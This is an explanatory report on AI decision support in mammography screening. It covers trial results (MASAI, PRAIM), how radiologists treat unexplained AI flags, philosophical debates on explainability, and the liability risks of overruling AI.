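| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, but not 10H | 2,385 | Two | 72 | 30 |
| 10H | 490 | Two | 136 | 278 |

More than a quarter of the women in the 10H group had cancer. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to hesitate before dismissing a 10H result, even without knowing what the AI responded to. The boxes in London had no scores, so radiologists couldn't tell from them how likely cancer was.

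This kind of influence can also do harm. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% when they reread the mammograms with AI at least six weeks later. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Individual assessments changed from suspicious to normal 168 times, 57 of them for women with cancer, and from normal to suspicious only six times. Some of these changes would have happened without AI, since radiologists don't always agree with their own earlier readings.

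### More cancers found, with fewer readings

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines their results with earlier ones from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and interval-cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

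| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| PPV | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The team had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening was therefore non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than the 20% margin. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily explain a difference of this size (p = 0.41).

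Sensitivity rose significantly with AI (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening out of all those found at screening or in the following interval, which was 338 / (338 + 82) with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) without. Most of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the other 65 probably had undiagnosed counterparts in the control group. Later screening rounds will find some of those. Others might never have caused harm, and finding such cancers leads to needless treatment. The results from Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring on this risk, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

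Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, including those at consensus discussions. The team did not measure the time saved.

The German third-reader study used the same algorithm in a different workflow. Radiologists there saw the AI's results only at the consensus conference, where they had to discuss every examination that scored 10. Lehnen and colleagues found that this workflow sent 61% more cases to the conference and led to 22% more recalls, with 9.5% more cancers detected. In MASAI, there were 3% more consensus discussions and 8% more recalls, with 29% more cancers detected.

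Radiologists in both studies got the AI's results without explanations, so missing explanations can't account for the difference between the studies. The workflow is a plausible cause, but Swedish radiologists also recall far fewer women than German ones, and the confidence intervals for the two increases in cancer detection overlap.

### Radiologists in MASAI still overruled the AI

In the full trial, radiologists recalled 38.9% of the 655 women in the 10H group. They did not recall the other 400 or so, although their instructions were to recall women in this group unless the finding was obviously false. Hernström and colleagues regard these decisions not to recall as an important safeguard against false alarms. Most of them were probably correct, but confirming this would require follow-up results for the group.

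A rough estimate suggests that some cancers were missed despite high AI scores. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which 45% of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers received a score of 10 from the same version of the AI. If that share held in MASAI, about 37 of the AI group's 82 interval cancers followed a score of 10, and radiologists dismissed nearly all of those results. The true number may be lower, because the radiologists in the earlier research had not seen the AI's scores. As in London, some of the cancers may also have been invisible at the time or outside the marked area.

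### PRAIM's safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which ran at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023 and covered 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use an image viewer with built-in AI for that examination. The viewer came from the Berlin company Vara, which is among the authors' affiliations.

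The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations, a little over half, as normal before anyone read them. A separate model, tuned to raise few false alarms, provided what the researchers call a safety net. Radiologists first read the mammogram without its help. If they recorded a normal result but the AI's score was above a high cut-off, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. They had to either accept the suggestion and change their reading, or reject it. If they changed it, the case went to a consensus conference that included both readers and a head radiologist.

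The table follows the alerts among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the viewer.

| Step | Women | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| AI score above the cut-off | 3,959 | 1.5% of all women in the group |
| Radiologist had recorded a normal result and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
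| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

The 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in this group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably true of most of them, but another radiologist also read each mammogram and may have flagged some independently.

For the study as a whole, the adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recall rates were similar. The rates needed adjusting because some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this partly because the AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once. The switching left the AI group with fewer suspicious examinations, so the researchers changed their analysis plan and reweighted the data to make the groups comparable.

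Without this reweighting, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Several checks supported the adjusted result, but adjustment cannot rule out hidden differences as well as random assignment can.

### Why radiologists accepted more of these alerts

In PRAIM, 24% of alerts led to recall, compared with 4.6% of flags in Stockholm that only the AI had raised. Missing explanations can't account for this gap either.

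Timing may be part of the reason. PRAIM's alert appeared while the radiologist still had the mammogram open and could easily change the reading. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that triggered the safety net, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Most of the panel reviews in Aberdeen took 30 seconds or less. (The 99 seconds include the first reading, though, and suspicious images take longer anyway.)

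It may also matter who has already given an answer. A Stockholm panel had to go against two colleagues to accept an AI-only flag, whereas a radiologist in PRAIM only had to correct their own reading. If the radiologist did so, the case went to the conference with a human reader's support. The conferences recalled half of the women referred this way, compared with 36% of all the women they discussed in the AI group. But correcting their own reading could also be harder for radiologists, because people tend to defend an answer they have just given, which may be one reason they rejected 52% of the alerts.

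The alerts were also rare, at roughly one for every 165 mammograms that radiologists read in the AI viewer. People are more likely to take an alert seriously if they don't have to dismiss dozens a day. But the high cut-off that made the alerts rare also made them more accurate, so PRAIM can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of accuracy.

The accuracy of the flags is probably the most important difference. Recalls after a PRAIM alert had a PPV of 38%, compared with 22% for the AI-only flags that Stockholm's panels accepted. If the two sets of flags had been equally accurate, PRAIM's PPV should have been lower, because its radiologists recalled five times as large a share of the flagged women. Part of PRAIM's advantage may come from cases that the other radiologist had also found suspicious, which Stockholm's AI-only flags exclude by definition.

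### Other ways to lose fewer cancers

A stricter threshold would make each flag more believable, but the AI would flag fewer cancers. In MASAI's first analysis, the 10H group contained 56% of the cancers found with AI support. If the AI had flagged only that group, it would not have flagged the 72 cancers among the other women who scored 10.

Services could instead set different cut-offs for different findings. Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers among women whose score of 10 came only from calcifications with an area score below 75. Leaving out those flags would have given the conference fewer false alarms without missing a cancer. But the team found this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data. Warren and colleagues add that a new X-ray system or software upgrade can change an AI's performance, so a service may have to adjust its cut-offs more than once.

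Developers can also let the AI use earlier mammograms, which would address the most common reason for dismissing flags in Aberdeen. Vara's system already combines scores from current and earlier images when both are available. That may have contributed to the high acceptance rate in PRAIM, but the study did not test a version without earlier images.

A third option is to recall women with very high scores automatically. In the first MASAI analysis, this would have added 301 recalls from the 10H group, raising the total by 35%. Even if none of those 301 women had cancer, the PPV for the 10H group would have been 28%, slightly above the 25% for ordinary double reading. That 28% is misleading, though, because it includes the 136 cancers radiologists had already picked out. The benefit of automatic recall depends on how many of the other 301 women had a cancer that a clinic could have confirmed.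 If almost none did, the added recalls would be almost all false alarms.

Feedback on outcomes might help radiologists learn which AI flags to trust. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than double reading in MASAI's first analysis and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have gained trust in the AI as they saw the results of their recalls.

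The figures only weakly support this. Subtracting the first analysis from the full results leaves about 26,000 women, among whom the AI group had 94 cancers and the control group 59. That gap is larger than in the first analysis, but chance could explain the change. Radiologists also recalled nearly the same share of the 10H group in both periods (39%, then 40%). If their trust had grown much, that share would probably have risen more.

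Routine feedback is also one-sided, because radiologists learn what the clinic found in the women they recalled but usually hear nothing about the women whose AI flags they dismissed.

### Testing explanations within a workflow

MASAI and PRAIM compared whole workflows. MASAI simultaneously changed the number of radiologists, the information they had before reading and the marks they saw afterwards. PRAIM combined alerts with tags for normal examinations. Neither study had a group that received the same AI results with explanations, so neither can show whether explanations would have led radiologists to accept more correct flags.

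Combining such trials does not solve this problem. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises against using its own pooled estimate from MASAI, Stockholm and a Korean study because the three studies addressed different questions. The Korean study is the closest of the three to American practice because one radiologist reads each mammogram in both. Its radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, with no significant change in recalls, but the study did not isolate the effect of explanations either.

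PRAIM's safety net would be a good place to test them. Researchers could add an accurate written description to a random half of the alerts and keep the cut-off, marked area and timing the same. They would also need to follow the women whose alerts radiologists rejected. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected the alerts for 1,156 women, and Eisemann and colleagues could not yet tell how many of those rejections were correct and how many were missed chances to find a cancer early.

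## Whether a doctor should act on an unexplained result: ethics and liability

Nobody has yet tested whether explanations would help panels accept the right flags, so for now doctors must decide what to do with unexplained ones. Suppose two readers have seen nothing on a woman's mammogram, but an AI system that did well in large trials flags it and draws a box, without giving a reason. A panel studies the box, still sees nothing it would normally act on, and has to decide whether to recall her.

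When an AI flags a woman's scan and nobody can explain why, calling her back will probably put her through a worrying wait and extra tests for nothing. But she may be one of the few women whose cancer the clinic could find early by doing so. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether anyone may rely on a result that nobody can explain. Lawyers and insurers are also concerned about what happens to a doctor who overrules the AI if it was right.

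### Is proven accuracy enough?

Some argue that doctors only need to know that a tool works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. Some convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. A radiologist's own judgement is also hard to inspect, since people often make up their reasons afterwards. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, which defends explanation, notes that opponents have called the preference for explainable systems a "lethal prejudice", because it could lead hospitals to choose less accurate ones.

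Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that drugs are the wrong comparison for AI. They point instead to X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because the machines can fail in ways the operator needs to understand. They add that trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients, so explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before testing it on anyone. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data.

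But a service can catch some of these failures without explanations. When the Google system flagged far too many women at one London service, counting the flags was enough to reveal the problem.

In the panel's case, the bigger problem with the accuracy argument is that overall accuracy doesn't measure how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the radiologists. An AI can find more cancers than one radiologist and still be wrong nearly every time it disagrees with two radiologists. In Stockholm, about one in 100 AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis, although the panels may have dismissed other correct flags.

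The panel needs to know how often women have cancer when the AI flags them and two readers do not. If that risk is at least as high as the risk at which the panel recalls other women, the panel has a good case for recalling this woman without an explanation. If nobody has measured the risk, the AI's good results in trials aren't enough to decide whether to recall her.

### Trusting the process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They look for four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

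- tests against known answers and real-world data;
- checks that the results do not depend on quirks of the model;
- a record of how earlier uses turned out;
- the judgement of experts.

They also doubt that explanations offer a firmer basis for trust. A heat map, for example, comes from a second procedure that interprets the screening AI, so doctors need grounds for believing that the interpretation is correct. If those grounds have to be another explanation, doctors will need grounds for believing that one too.

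"Most of the time" doesn't describe screening well, because most flags are false alarms. However reliable the AI is, the panel would be justified in believing only that this woman's risk is higher than it would be without the flag, not that she has cancer.

Durán and Jongsma also accept that a justified belief does not settle what a doctor should do. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. To be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Two panels could likewise agree on a woman's risk of cancer but disagree about whether it justifies recalling her.

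Véliz and colleagues object that a reliable system can become unreliable without anyone noticing. They imagine an algorithm that has learned to predict severe cancers among people who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes, but the algorithm still predicts severe cancers there, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would expose the problem, because it is hard to tell afterwards that a particular operation was unnecessary.

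This is a serious worry in screening, where some of the extra cancers that AI helps to find might never have caused harm. But it is a stronger argument for trials such as MASAI than for explanations. Even a perfect explanation of why a small tumour looked suspicious would not show whether the tumour would ever have become dangerous.

Véliz and colleagues also noticed that Durán and Jongsma appear to contradict themselves, writing that trust does not require transparency but elsewhere calling transparency necessary. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma maintain that reliabilism is a genuine alternative to transparency and that their list of evidence can be extended. They also say that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the data that went into it. A panel would therefore need to know, for instance, whether the AI had compared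 the mammogram with earlier ones.

### Can an explanation justify one decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the objection, doctors often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case and have to rely on intuition.

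Cinà and colleagues answer that the usefulness of explaining a single result depends on the data. If an AI working from health records singles out a patient's blood sugar and body mass index, a doctor knows what those mean and can judge whether they are relevant. The doctor can then weigh the explanation against other evidence, as doctors already do with conflicting test results. But Cinà and colleagues concede much of the point for images. When a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the AI responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Their argument is therefore weakest for images, the kind of data that screening panels use.

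A written description avoids part of this problem because the panel can check for the feature described. If the panel finds it, the feature is itself a reason to recall the woman. If not, the flag is still supported only by the AI's track record. The description might also lead the panel to see something that isn't there, since written explanations can make wrong advice more convincing.

Ghassemi would still use explanations to check whole systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks. Cinà and colleagues think doctors could help by reporting explanations that look wrong. For example, a panel might notice that the AI keeps flagging calcified arteries, even if no single explanation could settle one woman's case.

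### What the woman is owed

Defenders of explanation also argue that doctors who cannot say why they recalled a woman may struggle to answer to her for the decision. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners without being able to explain fully how they work. They argue that patients need their doctor to explain the options and what each would involve more than they need an explanation of the algorithm.

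Véliz and colleagues worry that an unexplained recommendation can hide a value judgement. An algorithm's recommendation of chemotherapy may depend on the assumption that a longer life is worth a certain amount of pain. If neither the doctor nor the patient can discover that assumption, the patient can't disagree with it.

The most important value judgement in screening is probably where to set the operating point, which trades false alarms against missed cancers. A service can disclose that choice even if nobody can explain an individual flag. The clinic could also tell a recalled woman that an AI had flagged her mammogram, that two readers had seen nothing, and how often women in her position have cancer. This would give her most of what she needs to decide whether to have more tests.

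It is less clear what a service owes women whose AI flags it dismisses. They would normally get a negative result and never learn that the AI and the doctor disagreed. Telling them would let them seek another opinion, but it would also frighten many healthy women, since most dismissed flags are false alarms.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues, more practically, that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that the greater accuracy doesn't help anyone if they ignore the results. But this depends on what doctors do in practice, and the radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM found more cancers with AI results that came without explanations.

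### Asking why they disagree

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (2026), Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma object to treating disagreements between doctors and AI as contests that one side must win, and criticise three common ways of settling them.

One option is for the doctor to defer to the AI. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI surpasses doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with it, although they worry about what this would do to patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues answer that high accuracy does not make an AI an authority on a particular patient, because the doctor may know things that it doesn't. Deference would also lead to more recalls in screening. If the Stockholm panels had accepted every case flagged only by the AI, they would have added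 1,800 recalls to the roughly 1,350 they made.

A second approach lets doctors overrule the AI. Many guidelines require this power but don't specify when doctors should use it, so a doctor who dislikes algorithms could discard a good result. The third approach is to ask another doctor. Pozzi and colleagues object that this takes time and may only produce a third opinion. Screening panels are a version of this, and a short delay matters less in screening than in an emergency. A bigger problem is that the panel members have the same training as the first two readers and look at the same image.

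Pozzi and colleagues would first ask why the doctor and the AI disagree. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding. The doctor has evidence that the AI lacks, but the AI's advice might still persuade her to give a short course of treatment.

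A screening panel could sort its disagreements with the AI in a similar way. If the marked area looks the same on an earlier mammogram that the AI did not use, the panel has extra evidence and a good reason to dismiss the flag. If the AI marked calcifications that the panel also sees but thinks are harmless, the panel should consider how often such flags have been right. If the panel can't tell what triggered the flag, as in the case above, more evidence would help. Collecting it usually means recalling the woman, so there is less room for compromise than in treatment, though repeating the mammogram sooner than usual might be one option.

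The approach is also hard to apply to large numbers of cases. Pozzi and colleagues reject a standard protocol for all disagreements, but panels like Aberdeen's have too many flags to analyse each one at length. A service could write a separate rule for each common source of disagreement, so that panels would discuss at length only the flags that no rule covers.

### How mock jurors judged radiologists

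A doctor who makes a defensible decision can still end up in court. In an American experiment led by Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, people were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had found it. The results returned to the news in November 2026 with *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

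In the experiment, 1,334 adults living in the United States considered two hypothetical lawsuits, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In two, the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two, the AI had found it. One version in each pair included the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed, and Bettelheim gives the exact figure for the last row.

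| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient's side when the AI had found the cancer.

Some participants were told the AI's error rate for the type of result it had given. If the AI had found nothing, they learned its false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. If it had found the abnormality, they learned its false discovery rate, the share of its positive results that are wrong. Bettelheim reports that a smaller share of these participants ruled against the radiologist. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is nearly perfect unless they are told its error rate.

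Error rates could matter a great deal in a lawsuit over a missed cancer. A juror who knew that most of the AI's flags were false alarms might see why a panel had dismissed one. Without that information, the juror would see only that the AI had flagged a cancer and the panel had dismissed it. Only wrongly dismissed flags can lead to such a lawsuit, so the jury would not see the far larger number that panels dismiss correctly.

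Hindsight makes a missed abnormality harder to defend. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, lay jurors can see it too, and they find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI's box also points out the abnormality, and the box was already there when the doctor made the decision.

The experiment has limits. Participants judged short hypothetical cases in which a single radiologist, rather than a screening panel, missed a real abnormality. The findings may also apply less to England, where courts normally decide negligence claims without a jury. The researchers did not vary whether the AI explained its result. People might more readily excuse a radiologist for dismissing an unexplained flag than for dismissing one with a written reason that turned out to be correct.

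### Deference and extra tests

If doctors expect to be judged this way, the safest course after an AI flag is often to order more tests, because a missed cancer is much more likely to lead to a large claim than an unnecessary ultrasound is. Bernstein warns of such defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. If the London panels had accepted every flag to avoid claims, recalls would have more than doubled.

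Fear of liability could also make doctors defer to an AI that finds nothing. Participants sided with the patient somewhat less often when the AI had also missed the bleed, especially if they knew how rarely its negative results were wrong. A radiologist might therefore feel safer dismissing a slight suspicion once the AI has marked the image normal. The experiment did not test how radiologists behave, but if they did defer in this way, some women's cancers would be diagnosed later.

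However, following the AI is not always the safer choice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) notes that legal scholars expect doctors to face more liability if they follow AI advice that departs from standard care. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), published by Medical Protection, a British organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, says that doctors may face a negligence claim if they reject good advice, and may become the obvious target for damages if they follow bad advice. The risk from following bad advice is probably small when it leads to recalling a patient, because further imaging is a normal response to suspicion. It would be greater if an AI recommended an unusual treatment.

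In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% of American breast radiologists named fear of lawsuits as a source of stress. The paper also notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. Yet lawsuits over AI seem rare. The head of The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, had seen almost none by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

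There is also little sign that legal fears made the European panels recall everyone the AI flagged. The Stockholm and Aberdeen panels were deciding about real patients and still dismissed nearly all the AI-only flags. American radiologists might behave differently, since they work under different laws and often decide alone.

Bernstein's team found that double-checking AI results could lower a doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit, Bettelheim reports, though busy doctors may not have time to do it. A short note made at the time, such as "unchanged since 2022", might also show that a radiologist considered the flag before dismissing it, but if the note turned out to be wrong, it could help the plaintiff.

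### Who should be liable, and what the law requires

Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. Radiologists were divided in a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, with 41% expecting radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI and another 41% favouring sharing it with the manufacturer.

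On November 9, 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy of lobbying for laws to protect doctors who reject an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Under the policy, vendors, manufacturers or distributors would be liable for harm from defective products. The AMA also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, Bettelheim reports. Such disclosure could give juries the error rates that made a difference in the experiment.

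Injured patients in England and Wales may find it hard to hold a manufacturer liable. Phillips explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers defective products, generally does not apply to standalone software. Patients may therefore have to prove negligence, although the Law Commission plans to review the rules.

The European Union's AI Act protects a doctor's power to reject a result. Pozzi and colleagues quote Article 14, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, as appropriate and proportionate. That provision does not require the system to give a reason for each result, although Cinà and colleagues note that the Act also contains transparency requirements. In the United States, the AMA's 2024 recommendations, which are professional guidance and not law, call for a person who can override the AI in most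 medical decisions. Both texts describe the power a panel uses when it dismisses an unexplained box, but neither passage explains when the panel should use it.
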